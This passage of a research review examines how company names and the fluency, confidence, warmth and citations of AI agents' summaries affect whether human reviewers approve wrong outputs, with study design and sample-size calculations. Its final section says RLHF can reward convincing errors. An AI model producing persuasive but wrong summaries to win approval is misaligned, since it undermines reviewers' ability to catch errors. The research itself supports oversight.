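If Nahar and colleagues had tested only sound comments, they would have concluded that labels made no difference. That is a good reason to include wrong outputs, since studies that use only sound text can't rule out an effect of labels on how people judge errors. This doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Sun and colleagues found a difference with ordinary health answers. People judging logic may also respond to a label differently from people forming an opinion about policy.

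None of these experiments compared one company with another, so their results may not apply to company names, particularly if the effect of a source depends on the task. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) tested more than 1,100 online workers on tasks with images, text and tables. It identified people's prior belief about how well a source suits the task as a key influence on how receptive they are to its advice. A company famous for its search engine might gain little trust from its name when its AI agent reviews a legal contract. A test that covers only the company's speciality would miss this.

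### Rewriting the wording

To vary only the wording, a researcher can list the claims in each summary, such as what changed, why, and which tests passed. Each rewrite has to make exactly those claims. The brand audit accepted a rewrite only if its numbers were unchanged, its length was within 15% of the original, and a second model found no fact added or removed. Kapadia and colleagues used three annotators who didn't know each text's intended style. A majority judged that the facts and recommendation stayed the same in all eight scenarios, but in five the annotators flagged extra material that might matter, mostly anecdotes in the online-community version. Cutting such material isolates the effect of wording better but makes the text less natural.

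Longer text can look more thorough, and it leaves readers less time to check the code. Exaggeration is harder to control than length. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked a model for increasingly persuasive explanations. Average lengths stayed fairly similar, but the most persuasive version contained exaggerated and manipulative language. If such text persuades some readers and puts others off, the two effects may cancel out in the average.

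The test should vary confidence separately from fluency, because "this will fix the refunds" and "this should fix the refunds" are equally easy to read but make different claims. A test of fluency should keep every hedge, such as "probably", and a test of confident wording should change only the hedges.

### Assigning people to conditions

Two names, two wordings, and right or wrong output make eight combinations. If each operator sees both names, differences between strict and lenient people cancel out and the test needs fewer operators. But an operator who sees a famous name on one change and an obscure one on the next may guess the purpose and compensate. Kapadia and colleagues compromised by giving each person one labelling condition but all three styles. An equivalent agent test would show each operator one maker's name, with both wordings and both right and wrong output. This also resembles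 a workplace where the employer has bought one company's agent. No operator should judge the same output twice, a rule that Sun and colleagues followed to avoid memory effects.

Students are cheap and easy to recruit. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) drew 486 of them from a university's psychology pool and kept 420 after exclusions, enough for eight conditions. But most psychology students couldn't review refund code, so there would be little scrutiny for a brand name to reduce. Working programmers could review it, but if 210 of them spent ten minutes on each of 20 changes, the test would take 700 hours of their time. One way to use less of that time is to run a large test with online workers on a simpler task and a smaller one with professionals. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared reliance in two such groups, experienced tutors and people from the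 recruitment site Prolific.

A single session measures first impressions, when operators have little to judge the agent by except its name and summary. Over several weeks, they would also learn how often the agent is right, and the researcher could see whether the name still mattered. But some operators would drop out, and colleagues might discuss what they had seen. In live work, someone would also have to remove every error the operators approved before it reached customers.

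### Recording more than the decision

The researcher should above all record the operator's decision on each output, because acceptance rates for right and wrong work give sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c). A log should also show which files the operator opened and which tests they ran. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* similarly recorded whether people checked a chatbot's citations, while varying their number and relevance. Manzey and colleagues found that people can open contradictory readings without taking them in, so the researcher should follow some decisions with a question about what the evidence contained.

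The test should measure time spent on the summary and time spent on the evidence separately. A fluent summary is quicker to read, and a single total would count the time saved as a loss of scrutiny. Long deliberation doesn't prove care either, since in Johnson's experiment, when the stakes were high, people who took longer were no better at resisting wrong advice. Operators should also state their confidence after each decision, to distinguish a reluctant approval from a complacent one. Withholding the explanation until they have made a first decision would show what it adds but would also change how they work.

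### Pay, preregistration and debriefing

Participants with nothing at stake have little reason to open the evidence, and their indifference may look like trust. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by online workers. Of the 88 that described the components of pay, 41 mentioned only a base payment. An agent test should instead pay operators for correct judgments, both when they accept right work and when they reject wrong work. A bonus tied to one kind of behaviour distorts the result. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses reduced reliance on the AI, but some participants said they had solved tasks themselves just to collect the money, even when they agreed with the AI.

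Paying people for accuracy doesn't necessarily improve it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that a bonus for correct ratings neither raised overall accuracy nor significantly reduced overreliance. Johnson told one group that the disease was life-threatening and promised them £4.50, which they could lose by making mistakes. The other group was told that the disease was mild and offered a £1.50 bonus. The high-stakes group took longer and accepted more wrong diagnoses. The groups had only 24 and 28 people, so the finding needs replication, but it is a reason not to rely on higher stakes to correct overreliance. The purpose of stakes in a test is to make the decision resemble real work.

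Before collecting data, the researcher should preregister the test by publicly recording the hypotheses, main measure, sample size and exclusion rules. The test records acceptance, files opened, time and confidence, so at least one of these will probably differ by chance. The main result should include everyone, because people who doubt a label may differ from those who accept it. Gallegos and colleagues ran a planned analysis without the people who disbelieved their label, which removed 29 from the AI group and 74 from the human group. The difference between the labels grew from 1.04 to 1.82 points and came close to significance.

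A false name deceives participants, so they need to learn the truth afterwards. Nahar and colleagues revealed the real origin of the comments. Johnson, who had misled people about the bonus, paid them all the full £4.50 and asked them to reconfirm their consent. If a test has put a real company's name on seeded errors, the researchers should say so plainly in the debriefing, particularly to operators who use that company's products.

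### How many people

Suppose operators accept 55% of wrong outputs under an unknown name, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 65% under a famous one. The usual formula for the number of judgments in each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the rise if it is real, at 80%. With p₁ = 0.55 and p₂ = 0.65, n is about 373 judgments of wrong outputs per condition. Judgments of right outputs don't count towards this figure.

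Five judgments from one person carry less information than five from different people, because some people are stricter than others. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, a design effect of 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, so the test needs about 522 judgments, or 105 people, per condition. With ρ = 0.3, it needs about 165 people per condition. A pilot can provide a rough estimate of ρ. The calculation also assumes the chosen errors are typical, so each person's five should be drawn from a much larger pool.

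Many studies are far smaller. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a survey of user studies at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, in which the median sample was 20 people. Under the same assumptions as before, a study with 25 people per condition has about a 28% chance of detecting the ten-point rise, and one with 20 per condition has about a 23% chance. With 25 per condition, a difference must reach about 14 points to be significant, so a study that detects the ten-point rise will overestimate it.

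A test that crosses name and wording can use the same 210 people to estimate both average effects, with 105 under each name and 105 under each wording. Testing whether articulate agents lower scrutiny in general or only under certain conditions requires estimating an interaction, which is a difference between two differences. The researcher has to estimate the effect of the name under plain wording and under fluent wording, then subtract one from the other. Each estimate uses half the data, and subtracting combines their errors, so the result is twice as uncertain as the estimate of the average effect. Interactions are also often smaller than average effects. The table shows roughly how many people are needed if the average effect of the name stays at ten points and each person sees only one name and one wording.

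| Rise in accepted errors, plain wording | Rise in accepted errors, fluent wording | Interaction | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 points | 20 points | 210 |
| 5 points | 15 points | 10 points | 840 |
| 7.5 points | 12.5 points | 5 points | 3,360 |

The last row is the case behind the rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). According to the same post, a study with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large. When such a study finds a significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times too big. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found a median power of 18% for interactions of typical size.

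If each operator sees both wordings, differences in how strict people are cancel out of the comparison. Under the same assumptions, the test then needs about 540 people instead of the 840 in the table, provided that wording affects everyone about equally. The researcher can also choose conditions in which theory predicts a large interaction. For example, if reputation matters most where checking is hardest, a test could compare changes that take two minutes to verify with changes that take an afternoon.

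## How reputation and brand names change reliance

Long before AI agents existed, researchers tested how reputation affects operators by describing the same automated aid in different ways. Their term for what an operator hears about an adviser's expertise or standing before seeing its work is "pedigree". If the aid performs identically under each description, any difference in how often people accept its wrong advice must come from the description.

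### One aid under two names

Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, asked students to find enemy targets in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. An automated aid then reported that a target could be present and gave its confidence as 25%, 50% or 75%. These figures matched how often a target was actually present. On a quarter of the trials, the aid gave no advice. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for each mistake, and learned the result every time.

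Eighty students worked with the aid. Half knew it as SUPER CONTRAST DETECTOR, developed by the country's top military research firm and already used by the US Department of Defense. The other half knew it as CONTRAST DETECTOR, from a small technical college in the Midwest. When the aid gave advice, students with the "expert" version reported a target 58% of the time, against 52% with the "novice" version. Counting trials without advice as well, they reported a target in 51% of the images that contained none, against 45%. The expert label made students more lenient in judging that a target was present (c = −0.17, against −0.03).

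The six-point gap is modest given how strongly the descriptions favored the expert aid. Besides naming the maker, they called the expert aid's algorithms "highly effective" and the novice aid's "relatively ineffective", and reported matching test results. The maker's name alone would probably have had a smaller effect. On the other hand, Spain dropped nine participants who gave the same answer on every trial. The aid always suggested a target, so anyone who always answered "present" was following it completely, and the exclusions may have removed some of the most extreme reliance.

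The students' overall scores did not differ significantly between the two labels. About half the images contained a target and both kinds of mistake lost one point, so the extra correct detections roughly offset the extra false alarms. But for an operator who approves refund code, a faulty change usually does much more harm than an unnecessary second look.

Spain also compared the students' behaviour with an optimal rate, but this analysis is questionable. On poor images, when the aid was 75% confident, students with the expert version reported a target 82% of the time. Spain treats this as too much compliance because only 75% of those images contained a target. But the students could barely tell which poor images contained a target, as their average d′ was close to zero. If someone can see nothing useful in the image, and gains and losses are equal, the best strategy is to always report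 a target at 75% confidence and never at 25%. By that standard, 82% was too low. Overreliance was clearer at 25% confidence, where students reported targets too often under both labels.

Theories of persuasion predict that reputation matters most where checking is hardest. In the smaller experiment by Spain and Bliss, with 41 students, the label mattered only on poor images. On those images, at 50% stated confidence, students raised false alarms 68% of the time with the aid labeled expert and 58% with the aid labeled novice. The larger experiment only partly supports the prediction. The label's effect on compliance depended on image quality and stated confidence, but its effect on false alarms did not depend significantly on either. Both experiments used the same task at the same university in the same year, and they may share participants, so the evidence for the prediction is weak.

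The students also couldn't check the aid's advice against the image, which had disappeared before the advice arrived. The results therefore show that a good pedigree can make people more lenient, but not whether a programmer who sees a respected name opens fewer files to check an agent's work.

### What happens when an expert makes mistakes

A high reputation also raises expectations that an aid can fail to meet. Before starting, students in Spain's study rated their trust in the expert aid at 4.82 out of 7 and in the novice aid at 3.64. After using the aids, they gave average ratings of 3.31 and 2.84. Trust in the expert aid fell further, and the gap shrank from 1.18 points to 0.47.

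In a luggage-screening experiment by Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), an expert label eventually reduced reliance on an automated adviser that was right 70% of the time. According to Spain, participants screened bags for contraband over 200 trials with advice from either a person or an automated system. The adviser was labeled an expert or a novice and was right 70% or 90% of the time. When the automated adviser was 70% reliable, participants followed the expert more than the novice at first, but by the end they followed the novice more. They also judged the novice to be more reliable, although both made mistakes equally often. At 90% reliability, they judged the expert to be more reliable.

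The usual explanation is the expectation that a machine will make no mistakes, which Dzindolet and colleagues called the perfect automation schema. People who hold it notice and remember each error, then underestimate how reliable the machine is. A grand description would strengthen the expectation and make the disappointment worse. *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization* (Madhavan, 2005) found that this happened more with machines than with people. When the advisers were labelled as novices, participants depended more on the automated adviser than on the human one. But after the advisers made errors, compliance with automation labelled as expert dropped significantly relative to compliance with humans labelled as experts.

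Throughout that study, participants still rated automation as more trustworthy than people in questionnaires, but they did not follow expert automation more readily than expert humans. A manager who relied only on the questionnaires would have predicted their behavior incorrectly.

Losing trust in an expert aid doesn't necessarily improve an operator's judgement. The expert and novice advisers were equally reliable, so preferring either one after 200 trials was a mistake. An operator who stops trusting a famous agent after a few embarrassing errors may start rejecting correct work.

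Spain had predicted a similar decline in compliance with the expert aid, but the planned test did not confirm it, possibly because the aid stated its confidence. If an aid gives its confidence as 50% and turns out to be wrong, the error doesn't contradict what it claimed. This remains a guess, because no group in the experiment used an aid that gave advice without a confidence figure.

The influence of a reputation can fade quickly. In a simulated warehouse study that Spain also describes, Mayer (2008) told people to expect high, standard or low performance from an automated management system. These expectations affected how much they depended on it only during the first session. But the students in Spain's experiment learned within seconds whether each decision had been right, while a programmer who approves a faulty refund calculation may hear about it months later, or never if no customer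 complains. With so little feedback, the maker's name could influence approvals for much longer than these experiments suggest.

Operators sometimes have two advisers who disagree, such as an agent and a colleague. In *Who's the real expert here?* (Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn, 2019), participants chose a route for a military convoy through a dangerous area, with advice from one human and one automated adviser. They leaned towards the human, and favoured the automated adviser only when it had a far greater pedigree. Madhavan's participants, who each had only one adviser, rated automation as more trustworthy. A machine's reputation may therefore count for less when a person is also giving advice. If a colleague has questioned a change, a well-known name on the agent may not be enough to get it approved.

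Even an unflattering description can raise trust. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* reports another luggage-screening experiment, in which the system was 70% reliable in one half of the task and 90% reliable in the other. One group learned nothing about the system beforehand. The other read about its functions and learned that it was new and had yet to establish its credibility. The second group trusted the system more and made better use of it. Experiments that compare only an expert description with a novice one could therefore understate the effect of the expert description, if both descriptions raise trust above what people would feel with no information.

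### Product names

A real product name brings associations that the researcher didn't supply. In a 2026 experiment reported in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg told 1,502 American adults that the advice came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Participants read conversations about diet, chest pain and egg freezing, then rated how credible the advice was and whether the patient should follow it.

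For the diet and chest pain conversations, the human nurse's advice averaged 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, ChatGPT's 3.21 and the AI nurse's 3.13. The difference between the two AI sources was well within chance. Landrum and colleagues expected the human nurse to score highest, but also thought people might treat medical specialisation as a sign of expertise. They suggest that ChatGPT's familiarity may have made up for its lack of specialisation. If so, familiarity and specialisation had effects of similar size that cancelled out. The experiment can't separate them because it had no unfamiliar general-purpose chatbot and no famous medical one.

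The content of the advice also mattered. Some participants read advice that matched common expectations, such as going to the emergency room for chest discomfort. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The surprising advice scored 0.34 points lower for credibility, about the same as the gap between the nurse and the AI sources. Surprise had a larger effect than the source on whether participants thought the patient should follow the advice. People seem to have judged the advice partly by whether it sounded right, regardless of who gave it.

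An average can also hide opposite reactions to the same name. Participants who were sceptical of conventional medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less benevolent. The correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.13), but they suggest that a company's reputation depends partly on who is judging it. Programmers who distrust large technology firms may check a famous agent's work more carefully because of its name.

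For operators, the main limitation of this study is that all the advice about diet and chest pain was accurate. Participants also made no decisions of their own. Higher ratings for the nurse could therefore reflect good judgement, and the ratings don't show how often people would have followed wrong advice from a nurse or ChatGPT.

In *Users do not trust recommendations from a large language model more than...*, McGrath, Cooper and Duenser (2024) asked 199 Americans three obscure questions, such as which country exports the most quartz. Each question came with a recommendation, written by ChatGPT for one group and taken from Google's search snippets for the other. Some recommendations were false. Participants started with a 20-cent bonus, gained five cents for a right answer, lost five for a wrong one, and could decline to answer.

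People relied on the two kinds of text about equally on all three questions and reported similar overall trust in them. Wrong advice lowered trust to a similar degree in both groups. The result is evidence against the idea that text from a language model inherently wins undeserved trust, and the test had real stakes and recorded people's actual choices. However, the test was small, with about 100 people per group, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in reliance on any one question only if the difference was around 20 percentage points. McGrath and colleagues also report that trust in the ChatGPT text dropped faster after the first question, but their F statistic of 1.01 is far too small for the significance level they report.

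Participants didn't know which system had produced the text, so the null result applies only to the wording and doesn't rule out an effect of the name. If people do rely more on ChatGPT than on a search snippet in everyday life, the reason could be its reputation or the experience of asking a question and watching an answer appear.

A brand name may also change how people react to a confident tone. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive effects of advising strength and brand familiarity on users' trust*, ran a laboratory experiment with 149 participants on an online recommendation agent that gave its advice more or less forcefully. A strong tone made the agent seem more credible and more benevolent to people who felt familiar with the brand, but less credible to those who didn't, and it raised their suspicions that the agent was dishonest or meant harm. If operators react in the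 same way, a confident summary would increase trust in a well-known company's agent and reduce it in an unknown company's. An experiment that used only unknown names could then suggest that confidence makes people more careful.

That finding bears on whether articulate agents lower scrutiny in general or only under certain conditions. But it is an interaction found in a fairly small sample, so the effect is probably smaller than reported. Liu and colleagues also measured beliefs about the agent, but people who think well of a familiar brand's confident recommendation may still check the price elsewhere.

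None of these experiments labeled the same right and wrong outputs with the names of competing AI companies and recorded which outputs people accepted. So they don't show how many more errors a programmer would approve because a change came from a famous company. The pedigree experiments came closer to measuring this and found a difference of several points in accepted errors, but they used invented aids and descriptions that implied much more than a name does.

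### Trustworthiness labels

Some researchers and regulators would like buyers to rely on an independent label instead of a company's reputation. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) tested a traffic-light label with 100 participants in Germany and Austria. The label showed whether a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI to a low, intermediate or high degree. The products were fictional smart fridges and voice assistants from fictional brands, and the computer assigned the labels at random.

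People trusted products with better labels more, were more willing to use them, and would pay more for them. Advertising slogans did not affect trust, even on products without a label. When participants later saw only the brand logos, they rated them about equally, whichever label had appeared beside them. Each brand was new to participants and had appeared with only one product, so a company that received red labels for years might be rated lower.

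Products without a label received about the same ratings as products with an intermediate label. In a voluntary scheme, the maker of a poor product would therefore do better with no label than with a red one. Pfeuffer argues that this favours labels with several levels over a simple certificate, because a missing certificate might mean only that nobody has assessed the product. But a red label can inform buyers only if the company has to display it.

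Like a company name, a label of this kind wouldn't help an operator tell an agent's faulty changes from its sound ones, because the same green light would appear on all of them. An agent could also earn that green light largely for how it handles data, since the Commission's criteria cover matters such as privacy and fairness as well as technical reliability. Pfeuffer collected only ratings of hypothetical products, so the study doesn't show whether people would check less when they see a green label.

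### When a reputation is deserved

If one company's agent is right 90% of the time and another's is right 80%, an operator can sensibly accept more of the first one's work. For an operator with a d′ of 1, and with equal costs for both kinds of mistake, the best c is about −1.4 for the 80% agent and −2.2 for the 90% agent. That difference of 0.8 is much larger than the 0.14 produced by Spain's expert label, so operators may give too little weight to a reputation that reflects a real difference in accuracy.

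But even a deserved reputation can't raise d′, the operator's ability to tell an agent's right changes from its wrong ones, because the same name appears on both. It can justify a different c. If 10 of the stronger agent's 100 changes were wrong, an operator with a d′ of 1 and a c of −0.5 would catch five of the errors and needlessly reject about 14 of the 90 right changes. If the company's name moved c to −1, the operator would catch about three errors and needlessly reject six right changes, so the team would keep eight more right changes and let through two more wrong ones.

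That exchange is worthwhile as long as accepting a faulty change does less than about four times as much harm as rejecting a good one. This may be true of a page layout but is unlikely to be true of refunds. The calculation also assumes that the operator reads as carefully as before. If the brand name leads the operator to read less, d′ falls too, and the operator accepts more faulty changes without the same reduction in needless rejections.

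A company's reputation also averages over many models and kinds of work, but its models can differ in ways that matter to an operator, such as how often they guess instead of declining to answer. In a hypothetical example, two models from the same company each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first guesses wrong on 24 and declines to answer 16, while the second guesses wrong on 2 and declines 38. About 29% of the first model's answers are then wrong (24 of 84), compared with 3% of the second's (2 of 62).

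The two models share a company name and could have the same reputation for knowledge, so an operator couldn't tell from the name or the reputation that the first model guesses. A measured error rate on the relevant kind of work would be more useful, though it wouldn't identify which answers were guesses.

### Names and AI reviewers

Teams use AI models to review other models' work, and a maker's name can affect these reviews too. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write blog posts on the same ten titles. The three models then chose the best post for each title and scored all 30 for quality. They did this with no names, the true names and two arrangements of false names.

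False names shifted the votes by up to 50 percentage points and the quality scores by up to 12. Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without names, 60% of the time under its own name, and only 18.5% of the time under Gemini's. Voting for the best of three posts exaggerates small preferences, since a slight change in opinion can move the whole vote. The researchers also changed all three names at once, so a post could lose votes because its own new name was less attractive or because a competitor's was more attractive. Blog posts have no correct answer, so the study measured inconsistency and could not count how often the models accepted errors.

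A model that prefers posts under its own name may be favouring itself rather than responding to the name's reputation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using ten newer models and no company names. The models rated sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. Identical sets averaged about 4.9 when labelled "your own selection" and 4.5 when labelled as another language model's selection. All ten models gave higher scores under the first label, and who had actually made the selection hardly affected the scores.

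Self-preference probably explains part of the earlier result, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT gave more votes to posts under Claude's name. Saraf and colleagues suggest models may have picked up such preferences from training data or later tuning. The three models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may favour different names.

These results matter to an operator who relies on an AI reviewer's verdict, though they don't measure how people react to company names. A team can easily remove the maker's name from the work before the reviewer sees it. It should also avoid telling the reviewer that the work is its own, since Chae and colleagues found that this alone raised the scores.

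## How fluent and confident wording changes reliance

Unlike the company's name, the wording of an agent's summaries can differ from one change to the next. It could help an operator tell right work from wrong, for instance if the summaries sounded less sure whenever the work was shaky. It could also make every change look equally sound. An articulate summary combines several features that can vary separately, such as its length, how sure it sounds, how friendly it is and whether it seems to cite evidence. These features might influence an operator by making the summary easier to read (processing fluency), but also in other ways.

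### Length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length and confidence of explanations in the same experiment. They showed 179 participants a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. The explanations came in three lengths. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave the answer and the model's level of confidence but no reasons.

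In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, people were more confident in an answer when it came with a short explanation than with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, where 0.5 is guessing. Since people became more confident without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, their confidence in wrong answers must have risen too.

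The experiment doesn't separate length from content, because the longer explanations also gave more reasons. The result is still relevant to an operator reading an agent's long summary, which combines the two, but it doesn't show that padding alone would raise confidence. The participants also had little besides the explanation to judge by. When they overruled the model on an exam question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. A programmer who can read the code depends less on the summary. Steyvers and colleagues also report confidence for each explanation length, but not how many wrong answers people accepted.

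### Confidence

The explanations in that experiment also described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. The researchers varied this wording independently of whether the answer was right. People's confidence rose at each step, for all three models and both kinds of question. The effect was larger and more consistent than the evidence on most other features of wording would suggest. But the unsure explanations differed in more than tone. They often included reasons for doubt, such as a need for further research, and it was sensible for readers to take those reasons seriously.

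*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports a related experiment with 1,364 people. Participants became more confident in their own answers after seeing a model's answer, especially when they also saw how confident the model was.

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, a forceful tone made an unfamiliar brand's recommendation agent seem less credible. People may react differently to a model that states its confidence than to an agent that presses its advice. The two newer experiments show that confident wording affects belief, but neither reports how many more wrong answers people accepted because of it, so we can only infer its effect on approvals.

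### Warmth

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded whether people accepted wrong answers from a chatbot. They gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with the chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Some participants had a neutral chatbot. Others had a warm one, which gave the same answers but added emojis, praise for the question and an offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

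Yazan and colleagues found that making the chatbot warmer multiplied the odds that a participant chose its answer by 2.1 when it was wrong (p = 0.030) and by 1.9 when it was right, though the second result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Someone with an even chance of agreeing with a wrong answer would agree about two times in three with the warm version. The paper emphasises the effect on wrong answers, but since the effect on right answers was similar, warmth seems to have made people more likely to accept whatever the chatbot said, with little change in how well they told right from wrong.

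The extra agreement with wrong answers did not significantly reduce accuracy. Each question had four options, so some people who followed the warm chatbot might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. The sample was also too small to rule out a real loss of accuracy.

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person, and the chatbot's warmth had no significant effect. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open them, while the correctness of the answer made no detectable difference. If operators have similarly fixed habits, a friendlier agent may get more approvals without changing how often they open the evidence. However, participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, against 5.7 for the warm one, so comparing the warm chatbot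 with a curt one might show a larger difference.

### Citations that look like support

A citation can be useful evidence, but readers may take it as a sign of quality without opening it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this in an experiment with 4,927 people representative of American adults. Participants read AI-generated search answers on subjects such as inflation, gun control and vaccines, and only some of them saw links to sources. Li and Aral randomly chose whether the links were accurate or were broken, invalid or made up.

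Links raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them with a friend, and it made no difference whether the links were valid. The effect was significant for only three of the nine questions (on inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI).

People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the results. If links had raised trust by making people stop checking, both measures should have fallen. People may have spent some of the extra time reading the list of links, and Li and Aral's averages don't show whether those who clicked on a broken link then trusted the answer less. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a feature that raises trust must reduce scrutiny.

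The experiment also doesn't show that links made people accept more wrong answers. An answer's text, and therefore its accuracy, was the same whether its links worked or not. In the refund example, the agent might report in its summary that all tests pass and link to a test log. Li and Aral's result suggests that the link alone could raise the programmer's trust.

### From a bare prediction to extreme persuasion

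An agent's summary usually combines several of these features, and its maker could strengthen them all at once. Marusich and colleagues came closest to testing this, and they recorded how people acted on right and wrong advice. Their 320 participants read tables of facts about people. Half judged whether a student would pass a class, and the other half judged whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Each table came with a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time.

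A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation, which was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive depending on their group. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot. After each of 20 decisions, participants stated their confidence and learned whether they had been right.

The researchers had predicted that more persuasive wording would raise reliance and lower accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction. The increase was smaller with the mildly persuasive explanation and only approached significance, and reliance was lower still with the extremely persuasive one. Neither accuracy nor the match between people's confidence and their accuracy differed significantly between the four groups.

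It may seem odd that people followed a mostly correct AI more often without becoming more accurate. With two possible answers, the arithmetic is:

change in accuracy = (share right × change in following right predictions) − (share wrong × change in following wrong predictions)

If 70% of predictions are right, following right predictions 3 points more often raises accuracy by 2.1 points, and following wrong predictions 7 points more often lowers it by the same amount. Accuracy therefore stays level only if reliance rises more than twice as much on wrong predictions as on right ones.

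Marusich and colleagues separated trials where the AI was right from trials where it was wrong. They found that when people saw explanations, their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones, and wrong predictions accounted for a substantial part of the overall increase. People had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong if they saw only its prediction, but less if they also saw an explanation. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

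People who saw the extremely persuasive explanations took much longer to decide, even though the timer started only once the whole text had appeared. They don't seem to have accepted the predictions without thinking, and may have been weighing claims that sounded exaggerated, or may just have been still reading. In the two persuasive groups, 23% and 24% of people were more accurate than the AI, compared with 30% and 31% in the other two groups, but a gap of that size could be chance.

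This is the best evidence against the idea that more persuasive wording steadily lowers scrutiny, but it has limits. With only 80 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference between neutral and extreme wording. The extreme explanations were also heavy-handed, while a well-written summary can be persuasive without exaggerating. Finally, participants learned after every decision whether the AI had been right, which operators often don't.

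### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Marusich and colleagues found their clearest difference between some text and none, so having an answer may matter more than how it is worded. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how access to an AI's answer affects people who can always decline to answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

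In the second experiment, people said "I don't know" or left the answer blank 44% of the time without AI advice and 3% of the time when they could ask for it. Across all the groups with no money at stake, 27.5% of answers were right without AI and 9.2% with it. So besides answering questions they would otherwise have skipped, some people must have given up right answers they would have reached alone. The third experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake.

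The last three experiments added pay for some participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and lost nothing by declining.

| Advice and pay | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, no pay for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request, pay explained once | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
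| On request, no pay for accuracy (repeat) | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, reminder of pay at each question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Shown automatically, no pay for accuracy | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Shown automatically, reminder of pay at each question | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Pay made people somewhat more careful. In the experiment that reminded them at each question, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without pay. But based on the rates in the table, people with access to advice in that experiment still lost about six cents per question, while those without it lost about half a cent. Both groups could have avoided losses by declining every question.

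Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to make the model fail. Someone who believes that chatbots are usually right has good reason to give a chatbot's answer rather than none. When the researchers tested three newer models on the same questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. The experiments show how badly that belief can mislead people where a model is weak, and how little the answers themselves put people on guard, but not how often people would go wrong with a model that is usually right.

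The researchers suggest that fluent answers lower the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. That may be true, but no group saw the same wrong answers in clumsy or hesitant wording, so the experiments measure the effect of having an answer at all. Operators nearly always have one, because an agent that has finished a task has already produced something to approve.

### How training can reward convincing errors

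A model's wording partly reflects how its developers trained it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This rewards outputs that look right to the raters, so if they miss an error because the argument for it is convincing, the training rewards both the argument and the error.

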